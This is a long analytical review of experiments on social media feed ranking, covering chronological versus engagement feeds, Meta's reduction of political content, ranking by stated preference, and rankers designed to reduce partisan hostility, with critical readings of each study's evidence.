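Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 25% of those switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching ranking off didn't move opinion back. An equal and opposite effect would have shifted views by about −0.12, but the estimate was +0.02, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from its p-value, of about −0.03 to +0.06. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the expected and estimated effects.

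Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people starting to follow accounts they had found in the ranked feed, which would stay in their feeds after a switch back to chronological order. X's ranked feed contained slightly more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts from political activists, and less than half as many from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). After the experiment, people who had been switched to the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account.

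The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinion. The researchers could check whom people followed for only 556 of those who had started on the chronological feed, so a gap of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently to ranking from those who hadn't. Weighting the two groups to match in characteristics such as age and education had little effect on the results, but differences in personality could still matter.

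If something similar happened on Facebook, the null result from 2020 would be weak evidence about the effects of earlier years of ranking, because participants would have kept the friends, pages and groups that the ranked feed had helped them find. This is plausible but untested, and X in 2023 was a more political platform with a different owner. Restoring chronological order might also do more for new users than for people who have spent years on a ranked feed.

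### Showing less politics

Meta went on to adopt the third remedy for everyone. In February 2021, the company announced tests that would reduce political content in the feed. It said it was responding to users who had told it they wanted less politics. The goal was benevolent and based on a stated preference. Users' behaviour suggested the opposite preference, since political posts got plenty of comments.

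*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline of the policy. Meta expanded the tests in August 2021 and had applied the change worldwide by July 2022. In April 2023, it also stopped the feed from showing several political posts in a row. On 7 January 2025, after Trump's re-election, it ended the policy and relaxed its moderation rules.

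To see what happened to news, Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million posts by 40 national US news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. The posts had drawn 7.9 billion reactions, such as likes, which the researchers used as a proxy for visibility because they had no complete record of how many people saw each post.

The average number of reactions to a news post fell 78%, from about 2,400 between April 2020 and March 2021 to about 520 between June 2023 and spring 2024. But interest in news was unusually high in the first period, which included a presidential election and the first year of the pandemic. Compared with the average of about 1,550 in the two years before that period, the fall was about two thirds.

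### Separating ranking from supply and demand

Talaga and colleagues checked whether reactions could also have fallen because outlets posted less or because people lost interest in news or in Facebook.

- **Supply:** The number of news posts stayed fairly stable, and weekly changes in it had almost no relationship with reactions.
- **Interest in Facebook:** Reactions to 21 pages that had nothing to do with news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL, rose by 78% over the same period. The number of Americans on Facebook was also fairly stable.
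- **Interest in news:** Visits to the websites of some of the same outlets held up, and news sharing didn't fall on other platforms. The share of Americans who got news on Facebook even rose, from 28% to 32%.

The comparison with other pages is a difference-in-differences analysis. It assumes that, without the policy, reactions to news and non-news posts would have changed by the same proportion, as they roughly had before 2021. News reactions fell to 0.22 times their earlier level, while non-news reactions rose to 1.78 times theirs. Dividing 0.22 by 1.78 gives 0.12, which implies that the policy cut news reactions by 88%.

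That estimate is probably too high. A feed has limited space, so showing less news means showing more of something else, which may be why Walmart and the NFL gained. If so, the policy changed the comparison group too. The raw decline of between two thirds and 78% doesn't have this problem, but it includes the effects of any other causes.

The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the data and matched them with Meta's announcements. The largest falls came around April 2022, shortly before Meta extended the policy to more users, and around June 2023, soon after the further cut that April. These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team found 399 relevant announcements in about nine years, or roughly one every eight days, so almost any turning point would have one nearby. The divergence from other pages and the steady web traffic are more convincing, and together they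 make ranking the most likely main cause.

Low-quality outlets lost the most. This group is roughly the bottom third of 40 national outlets by published ratings, so it isn't limited to sites that invent stories. Over the nine years, low-quality outlets averaged about 2,900 reactions per post, compared with about 900 for high-quality ones, and their lead was clearest around presidential elections. While the policy was in force, all three quality groups fell to similarly low levels.

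The policy removed the advantage that low-quality outlets had, but partly by making good journalism harder to find. Ending the policy didn't help high-quality outlets either. Average reactions rose from about 630 to 1,190 per post, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The best estimate for the start of this rise is 9 December 2024, a month before Meta's announcement, and the data stop five weeks after the announcement. The election and the start of Trump's presidency may therefore explain some of the rebound.

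### Less news for people who asked for less

Whether the policy harmed users depends partly on what they wanted. People who said they wanted less politics and then saw less got what they asked for. Unfollowing political pages would hardly have achieved this, since Zaman and colleagues found that political posts often appear on pages and in groups about other things. Anyone who wanted news could still visit a news site, and the steady web traffic suggests that people did. It would also be odd to override a clear request because people click on political posts, since the 2018 formula went wrong by relying on clicks and comments.

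The case against the policy is that many people learn about public affairs by accident. People who follow politics closely will find the news anyway, but someone who opens Facebook to look at family photos may see no other news that day. The reshare experiment supports this, since people knew less after political news in their feeds fell by more than half. Politically uninformed voters also affect everyone else.

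*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a field experiment in which using Facebook had both effects. This gives each side some support, but the result is about Facebook as a whole, so it doesn't show that news was what made people feel worse.

For someone who asked for less politics and doesn't miss it, a small loss of news knowledge seems to be a side effect rather than a harm. The policy is harder to defend for everyone else, because it applied to all users, including people who had chosen to follow news pages and had never asked for less. "Less politics" is also an ambiguous request. Someone tired of relatives arguing about immigration may still want to know that a new immigration law has passed, and a ranking rule that lowers both kinds of post can't satisfy that person. Letting each user choose would have respected the request better than a single rule for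 everyone, although people who turned news off would still have learned less from news they came across by chance.

Talaga and colleagues found a large fall in reactions to news. They did not study how the policy affected users or public opinion, so their data can't show whether people were happier with their feeds or knew less about politics as a result.

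## Ranking by what users say they want

Facebook showed everyone less politics because some users had asked for less. A recommender could follow stated preferences much more closely by asking people about individual posts and using their answers to rank similar ones. An audit of Twitter suggests that a feed ranked this way would be calmer than one ranked by predicted engagement. But it would mostly remove hostility toward the reader's own political side and keep attacks on the other side.

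### Why people choose things they don't value

Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for the preferences that people's choices imply. Ranking by engagement relies on these, since it assumes that someone who watches a video wanted to watch it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, drop this assumption. In their model, every item has two values for each user. Enrichment is the benefit the user gets from consuming the item, judged by what the user genuinely wants. Temptation is the item's immediate appeal, whatever its benefit. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

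choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much enrichment matters to the user when choosing. The user's later rating follows the same formula with a larger λ, because people usually think more when rating something than when clicking on it.

Suppose a video service offers someone a documentary and a set of prank clips. The item values below are invented, but the weights (0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating) are typical of the researchers' simulations.

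| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Prank clips | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

A user may choose to watch clips but would rate a documentary higher. A system that learns from choices will recommend more clips, while one that learns from ratings will recommend more documentaries.

The assumption that ratings reflect enrichment better than choices do is plausible and has some support. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, where people watched films in an order that differed from the preferences they stated when adding them to the queue. But ratings in the model still depend partly on temptation, so they aren't a pure measure of what benefits people.

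### When a good recommendation goes unwatched

Recommending only the most enriching items can also fail, because people can leave. Suppose the user's alternative is a gambling app with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 7, for a choice score of 5.5. If the service recommends only the documentary, the user goes gambling and gets 1 unit of enrichment, whereas the prank clips would have provided 3. A popular science show with 6 for both values would do better still, since its choice score of 6 beats the gambling app's. But if the service recommends the show and the clips together, the user picks the clips and gets 3 units of enrichment instead of 6, so in this model an extra recommendation can leave someone worse off.

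The best recommendation also depends on the alternative. If the user should be revising for an exam (enrichment 9, temptation 3, choice score 4.5), the science show becomes a harmful distraction. The service should recommend either the documentary, which the user will ignore, or nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes a similar rule for outings. Its system would recommend a restaurant across town only if the meal was likely enough to be worth the journey.

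*Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film nearly four hours long, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there were fewer alternatives.

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items and alternatives outside the platform. Their recommender, which weighs how enriching an item is against how likely the user is to choose it, produced more enrichment than four simpler ones. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, recommending by clicks even beat recommending by ratings, because it kept users away from those less enriching alternatives.

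These results mostly show what follows from the model, since the simulated users follow its assumptions about how people behave. A further test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the recommendations that people had chosen from, and they assumed that ratings measured enrichment alone. They also say the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than social networks, where people take in most posts as soon as they appear.

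### Three versions of a Twitter feed

Smitha Milli and colleagues report the most direct evidence in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Some people took part more than once, so there were 1,730 surveys in total.

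Participants saw the posts from both feeds in random order. For each post, they answered questions about:

- how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how the post made them feel
- whether the post was about a political or social issue and, if so, which way it leaned
- whether the author of a political post expressed "anger, frustration, or hostility" towards the opposing side
- whether a political post made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right
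- whether they wanted to be shown posts like it when they used Twitter (yes, indifferent or no)

The researchers then used the answers to the last question to build a third feed. They gave each post 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts from the two original feeds. They broke ties at random.

The table shows how the engagement and stated-preference feeds differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

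| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Wish to see similar posts | +0.06 | +1.1 |

About 8.5% of posts in the chronological feed were hostile, compared with 11.6% in the engagement feed. Anger was low in both. On a scale where 0 means "not at all" angry and 1 means "slightly", the average post scored 0.35 in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the engagement feed.

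Overall, people wanted the posts chosen by the engagement ranking slightly more than the newest ones. But they wanted the political posts it chose less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the people who wrote those political posts were much angrier. Milli and colleagues note that, in Twitter's own experiments, engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political posts, then, what kept people on Twitter seems to have differed from what they said they wanted, much as the temptation model predicts.

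### How much the stated preferences achieved

The gain in satisfaction, 1.1 standard deviations, is large almost by definition, because the researchers picked the posts people had said they wanted and then measured success with the same answers. A real platform would have to predict those answers for posts the user hadn't yet read, and it would make mistakes.

Most of the reduction in anger also came from including calmer chronological posts, rather than from asking people what they wanted. The stated-preference feed drew on both original feeds, and ten posts picked at random from the combined pool would have been roughly halfway between the two. That accounts for over 60% of the reduction in anger, partisanship and hostility relative to the engagement feed, and people's answers account for the rest.

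The stated-preference feed was still slightly angrier and more hostile than the chronological feed. This may be partly because of where its posts came from, and a platform that ranked everything by stated preference might do better.

### Whose hostility disappeared

About 9.3% of posts in the stated-preference feed were hostile, compared with 11.6% in the engagement feed. Almost all of this reduction came from showing fewer posts that attacked the reader's own side, while the proportion attacking the other side stayed roughly the same. The stated-preference feed was also less partisan, mainly because it showed fewer posts by political opponents.

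Suppose 12 of every 100 posts in a left-leaning reader's engagement-ranked feed are hostile, six attacking the left and six attacking the right. The reader says they don't want three of the attacks on the left but do want all six on the right. The new feed has nine hostile posts, a quarter fewer than before, but two thirds of them attack the reader's opponents, up from half. The left-right split is invented, but the totals are close to those in the audit.

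Such a feed could reinforce what people already believe. They would learn less about what their opponents think but still see reasons to dislike those opponents. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the engagement and stated-preference feeds in how posts affected readers' feelings about either side, so seeing fewer hostile posts didn't clearly make people like their opponents more.

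People in this study had time to reflect and still wanted to see their opponents attacked. This is a problem for the temptation model, in which users click on one thing but value another on reflection, so asking them what they want corrects for their impulses. Milli and colleagues contrast this result with a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a more deliberate preference.

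It is less clear whether the side effect is a harm. Someone who sees fewer insults about people like themselves may be better off, and may not have learned much from the insults. Losing civil posts from the other side would be worse, but the pool may have contained few of those, since engagement ranking had picked about half of it. The audit also didn't test whether anyone's beliefs changed.

### Putting calmer posts first

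The researchers also tried a variant of the stated-preference feed that, when two posts had the same score, put the one without hostility first instead of choosing at random. In this feed, 5.4% of posts were hostile, less than half the proportion in the engagement feed. The posts were less partisan than in the chronological feed, and readers' feelings about their opponents were slightly better, by 0.05 standard deviations. The variant also did not increase people's exposure to posts from their own side.

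This tie-break did not lower stated preference. The average answer was 0.90, compared with 0.89 when the researchers broke ties at random. A tie-break could hardly lower the average, because it only swaps posts that the user wants equally. The tiny difference probably comes from how the analysis counts replies and quoted posts.

The variant had many ties to break because people could give only three answers. The average answer in the chronological feed was about 0.5, so at least half of the answers must have been yes, which would leave many posts tied at the top. A platform that predicts a precise score for each post would have almost no ties. To reduce hostility by the same amount, it would have to lower the scores of hostile posts, so it would sometimes show people a post they wanted less. The audit doesn't show how large that loss would be.

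There may be other drawbacks. The question about hostility also covered anger and frustration, so a post expressing justified anger at a minister would rank below a cat photo with the same score. The feed would also reflect the designer's judgement that calmer posts are better, not just users' wishes. That judgement may well be right, and some field tests of altered feeds have relied on a similar one, but it would need a justification other than what users said they wanted.

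A platform would also need to identify hostile posts without asking readers, which seems feasible. When Milli and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to label the posts, the engagement feed was 0.25 standard deviations more hostile than the chronological one, almost the same difference as in the readers' answers. However, the model's labels may still have differed from the readers' answers on individual posts.

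### Nobody used the new feed

The comparison between the engagement and chronological feeds is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and each person rated posts from both feeds. The stated-preference feed was an exploratory addition, and nobody scrolled through it. If people had used it, they might have found it dull after a week or started following different accounts. People who write posts might also have changed what they wrote so that more readers would say they wanted to see it.

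The pool of posts was also very small. The two original feeds shared an average of 2.35 posts, so the researchers were choosing ten posts from about 18, whereas X's recommender starts with roughly 1,500. With that many posts to choose from, a stated-preference feed could become far more one-sided, or it could include civil posts from the other side that people are happy to read.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and 77% leaned left. They were also willing to install a browser extension for money. The audit covered one platform for just over two weeks, and its questions about political opponents measured reactions to single posts. Those reactions may not last. In the 2020 election experiments, three months of a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization.

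### Telling a feed what to show

Feedback buttons, like surveys, produce much less data than ordinary behaviour. Meta (2022) put the gap for its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons at a few orders of magnitude. The feedback could also be hard to interpret. Some users liked a post and then asked to see fewer like it, perhaps because they had seen enough.

Language models have made it easier for users to ask for something specific. A recommender represents posts as positions in a mathematical space, with similar posts close together. Instagram explains that language models can now describe a cluster of these posts in words, such as "men's fashion". Users can then see which interests the system has inferred and correct them. Social Media Today reports that Instagram began testing its version of this tool, Your Algorithm, on its short videos in October 2025 and has since extended it to the main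 feed.

On 13 October 2026, Facebook began letting users describe what they want in their own words, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. If someone marks a post as interesting or not, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. The company says recommendations respond immediately.

These controls could avoid the ambiguity of "less politics", since a user can ask for political news without relatives' arguments about it. But a user can also ask for fewer posts from the other party, and the audit suggests that many people would like that. A control that follows such requests could produce the same one-sided feed.

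### When behaviour contradicts a request

Suppose someone asks for fewer true-crime videos and then watches one to the end. The system could treat this as a change of mind or as a lapse. If the user made the request because they find true crime hard to resist, the lapse is what they wanted help with, and a system that recommends more true crime because they watched the video will undo the request. But people do change their minds, and a request made in a bad mood shouldn't determine their recommendations for years.

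Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, points out that Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals. If an instruction is just one more signal, users can't tell when it will stop working. For example, suppose a user asks for fewer true-crime videos but still watches 12 a day, and the system gives the request the same weight as 100 watched videos. The videos would outweigh the request on the ninth day. The request would last longer if the feed showed fewer of them, but the user wouldn't know how much longer.

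Requests for more of something can also expire. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a written request changes the feed for three days, according to Meta (2026). Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). Expiry makes sense for a passing interest, such as an election or a tournament. It works less well for things people value but find easy to put off. Someone who asks for history lectures but keeps scrolling past them may stop seeing them once the extra weight ends.

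Trattner wants an explicit removal or pause to last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while the effect of a milder "show less" request could still change with the user's behaviour. This seems sensible because it lets people choose how firmly to commit themselves. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors similarly recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

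Meta's descriptions explain how its controls are supposed to work, but they aren't evidence that people get what they asked for. Trattner proposes checking whether excluded topics come back early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because interest in a topic can fade on its own. In his example, someone reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests, then loses interest when the results are reassuring. If that person asks for fewer medical videos, the number will probably fall anyway as they stop watching them, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the control's effect. A platform could avoid this by applying some requests immediately and others, chosen at random, a few weeks later. It would still need to ask people whether they were happier with the result, and even a control that works perfectly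 doesn't help users who never open the settings.

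## Feeds designed to reduce hostility

People who can choose what they see may still ask for attacks on their opponents, so some researchers have built feeds that favour less hostile posts whatever users request. Three teams tested such feeds around the 2024 US presidential election, with partial success. In the largest test, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed slightly, but people also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Much of that decline may have been discomfort at reading unwelcome posts, although the published results can't rule out a real loss to users.

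### Rewarding appeal across a divide

Engagement ranking can put a post first because one group reacts to it strongly. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose a post attacking a mayor gets 200 likes from left-leaning users and none from right-leaning ones, while a post about a new bus route gets 40 from the left and 35 from the right. Ranking by total likes puts the attack first, 200 to 75, but ranking by the smaller of each post's left and right counts puts the bus route first, 35 to 0. X uses a version of this idea for Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts.

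Researchers at CNetS, a centre at Indiana University, proposed scoring posts by the emotions they provoke and the political diversity of the people who react. Other designs score posts by their text, so they work before anyone has reacted.

The CNetS proposal was a finalist in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for feeds meant to improve relations between groups. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues tested three entries and two designs of their own on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X.

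### Five ways to change a feed

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened one of the sites, the extension intercepted the first batch of posts, usually about 50, and sent the text to the researchers' server. The server returned an altered feed after half a second. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay.

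| Ranker | What it did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | A nurse's account of a night shift rises from 30th place to 15th |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | A post calling the other party's voters idiots falls from 3rd place to 18th |
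| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes | An attack on a senator gives way to a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political or social issues with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties | A joke about Trump voters gives way to a story about a bill that both parties backed |
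| Add News | Added reports from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | Someone who often sees posts about storms gets a news report on hurricane damage |

The solar example comes from the researchers' instructions to the language model that chose the posts, and the others are invented.

The two reordering rankers differ only in how they score posts. Uprank Bridging averages a post's scores for six good qualities. The other subtracts from that average half of the post's score for manipulative content, such as fearmongering, and half of its score for toxicity. Suppose someone writes a moving account of losing their health insurance and calls the politicians responsible scum. If the post scores 0.6 for good qualities, 0.4 for manipulation and 0.6 for toxicity, its total is 0.6 under the first ranker but 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 under the second. A calm post that scores 0.5 for good qualities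 and 0 for both manipulation and toxicity would rank below it under the first ranker and above it under the second.

These scores are proxies. Before the experiment started, the researchers found that one of them, intended to measure nuance, mostly measured comment length, so they dropped it.

### A slightly narrower gap

The main measure of affective polarization combined how warmly people felt towards each party's voters, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.004 to 0.05.

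People rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other party on the thermometer, and the new feeds narrowed this gap by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues equate this reduction with reversing about two and a half years of rising polarization in the US. Taken alone, the thermometer result falls just short of statistical significance.

About half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, although neither half is statistically significant on its own. Someone who comes to dislike both parties equally counts as less polarized, which isn't obviously a gain.

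The new feeds had no significant effect on empathy for opponents or support for political violence, but Stray and colleagues report a 1.7-point rise in trust in other people on a 100-point scale. The question as printed runs from 0 for "most people can be trusted" to 100 for "you can't be too careful", so a higher answer means less trust. The researchers presumably reversed the scale before analysing it, but they don't say so.

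The table shows the results for each ranker, with polarization and experience in standard deviations and time in minutes a day. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Time on X | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* |
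| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* |

A platform would presumably adopt one ranker, so the average across the five doesn't describe a feed anyone would use. The researchers had decided in advance to pool the rankers because each group was too small to measure such small effects well. They also warn that they can't reliably tell which ranker worked best.

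### What the experience questions asked

The experience index comes from four questions about the previous two weeks, which participants answered separately for each platform:

- whether they had experienced a meaningful connection with others
- whether they had learned something useful or important
- whether they had witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively
- whether they had come across content they considered bad for the world

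The index fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, equivalent to about two percentage points on a yes-or-no question that half of people answer yes.

The paper's abstract describes the result as an increase in reports of negative experiences. However, the index also counts good experiences, so it could have fallen because people made fewer connections or learned less. Stray and colleagues originally registered meaningful connections and experiences as separate outcomes but later combined them, and they don't report the individual answers. They also don't break the index down by platform, so it isn't clear whether Facebook, Reddit or X accounted for the change.

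The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the fall. Each had a significant effect, at least two and a half times as large as any other ranker's.

### Why experiences got worse

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about political opponents may be "a downer". This fits the two rankers responsible, since both showed people posts they might not have wanted to see.

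The team also admits that it had no proper cycle of user testing, so the added posts may have been clumsy. For instance, the process that rated new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed around 12 January, and the ranker then served posts more than three days old. The final survey ran from 10 to 20 January, so many people answered it while their feeds contained these old posts. Both rankers also used posts from accounts that people didn't follow, which could have crowded out posts from friends and made meaningful connections less likely.

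Diverse Approval helps distinguish between these explanations. It also added unfamiliar posts to people's feeds, but it chose ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to find valuable, interesting and engaging. Its effect on people's experience was close to zero. Adding unfamiliar posts therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make the experience worse, and the content of the posts probably matters. However, the designs differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content.

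Chance is a weaker explanation. If the feed had no effect, ten independent outcomes would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. A strict correction for ten tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The change in experience is still significant at that threshold (p is about 0.002, calculated from the published estimate), but the change in polarization isn't (p is about 0.02). This experiment therefore provides stronger evidence for the side effect than for the intended benefit.

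### Wellbeing and news knowledge

The worse experiences had no detectable effect on general wellbeing, which Stray and colleagues measured with questions about mood, energy and sleep. The confidence interval rules out an average fall of more than about 0.04 standard deviations.

News knowledge didn't change on average either, even with the ranker that added news, but it may have fallen in one group. Among people who didn't identify with or lean towards the Democrats, scores fell by 0.147 standard deviations, while Democrats' scores showed no significant change. The experience index fell mainly among Democrats, by about 0.050 standard deviations, compared with a non-significant 0.015 among everyone else.

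These differences need checking before anyone relies on them, because the analysis, as Stray and colleagues describe it, assumes that both political groups would have changed in the same way over time without the new feeds. That is doubtful during an election that one side lost, especially as each survey tested people on different headlines. Democrats might have had worse experiences online after November whatever feed they used.

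### More time on X

Stray and colleagues report that the new feeds increased time spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day, and reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. Participants averaged about three minutes a day on X, so the increase there was roughly 11%.

These figures are supposed to cover all five rankers, but they almost exactly match the supplement's figures for just the two reordering rankers. This may be because the analysis lines people up by the date their feeds changed, and the other three rankers started about a month after the date it uses for most of the control group. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives only eight extra seconds on X, and Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute.

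The team doesn't know why X differed from the other platforms. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford guesses that X's normal feed had become so infuriating that people found the new ones a respite and stayed longer. If so, the extra time is a side effect but hardly a harm. The extension measured only browser use, so some of the extra time could have moved from people's phones.

### Who took part and who left

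The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit their sample. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and counted as participants. The others can't have left because of the new rankers, since everyone kept their normal ranking for at least the first 14 days, but their departure does make the sample less typical.

Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, but 53% of participants answered at least one of the two surveys sent after the feeds changed. That share was almost the same in the control group and the groups with new feeds, so it's unlikely that large numbers of people left because they disliked a new ranker. A few very unhappy people could still have left unnoticed, which would make the fall in user experience look smaller than it was.

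At least 30% of participants' social media use had to be on a computer, and their phones still showed the ordinary feeds. This probably weakened both the benefit and the side effects. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the feeds changed, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from X, although the smaller sample makes this uncertain.

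The last survey also came earlier than "six months" suggests, when the two reordering rankers had been running for about four months and the others for about three. The team calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but it hasn't shown that they grow over time or would last for years.

### Pushing hostile posts down on X

A shorter experiment targeted hostile posts more directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to alter the X feeds of some of their 1,256 participants during the 2024 campaign. *Science* published the final version in November 2025.

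A language model checked each political post for eight features, including support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased treatment of political facts. The extension moved any post with at least four of them. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The extension pushed hostile posts down the feed in one experiment (727 people) and added more of them in the other (529 people). Both experiments lasted ten days, and the feeds changed after the first three.

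Moving hostile posts lower in people's feeds made them 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), while adding hostile posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. Stray and colleagues compare the 2.1 degrees with their own result of 1.5 degrees, but theirs is a reduction in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. Only about half of that reduction came from warmer feelings towards opponents.

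The larger effect on X is plausible because the treatment was stronger. Participants were eligible only if at least 5% of their feed was political, and hostile posts made up about a tenth of what they saw before the change. The extension cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. However, the effect was measured after only a week of altered feeds, so a lasting effect could be smaller.

Piccardi and colleagues found no clear harm to the people who saw fewer hostile posts. These participants reported less anger and sadness while using X, but not in a survey after the experiment. Across both experiments, about three quarters of people noticed no effect on their experience. The earlier version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent on X, but ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that in the published version people spent somewhat less time there and liked fewer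 posts. Lower use may be bad for X without clearly harming users.

The final survey covered political attitudes and emotions, so it couldn't show whether people had missed anything useful. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove posts because doing so might raise concerns about censorship. But a post that people have to scroll a long way to find is nearly as hidden as a deleted one. Some readers may want to know that people are calling for opponents to be jailed, even though such posts are unpleasant.

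### Turning down extreme users on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues used this to compare three feeds among 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). One feed imitated the engagement ranking of larger platforms, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to people who post a lot, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive posts more likely.

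The engagement feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological feed after the election. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) attributes the reduction in toxicity to limiting extreme users without judging content. But Northwestern's description of the ranker shows that the team also targeted toxicity directly, so some of the reduction was by design.

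The one adverse result was mild. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, people rated the diversified feed's content as slightly less enjoyable, though they enjoyed the platform as much or more. The Challenge had a similar finding, but here the less enjoyable posts didn't lower people's opinion of the service.

The diversified feed also gave people a more accurate idea of what others on Bluesky thought acceptable. According to Kellogg Insight, people on the engagement feed thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Correcting that belief could, in principle, encourage people to write such posts, but the researchers found no significant change in how often people posted or engaged with toxic content.

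The diversified feed didn't significantly change how much hostility people thought others felt. But the researchers had designed the experiment to detect effects of about 0.20 standard deviations, seven times as large as the fall in polarization in the Challenge, so it could easily have missed smaller effects, good or bad. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to a platform whose users are more evenly split politically.

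### Discomfort or harm

Upsetting posts on social media don't necessarily harm the people who see them. Someone who reads an accurate report about a war might answer yes to both negative questions in the Challenge's survey and still be glad to have read it. Losing contact with friends would be closer to a harm, because people would get less of what they use social media for. Researchers can't use the combined index to distinguish these cases.

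The lack of any detectable fall in wellbeing suggests that the worse experiences were mostly discomfort. But people who saw the added news didn't become measurably better informed, which weakens the argument that the discomfort was a necessary part of learning more. Add News did at least reduce polarization. Challenging Stereotypes made experiences worse by a similar amount without a significant reduction in polarization, so there is less reason to ask users to put up with it.

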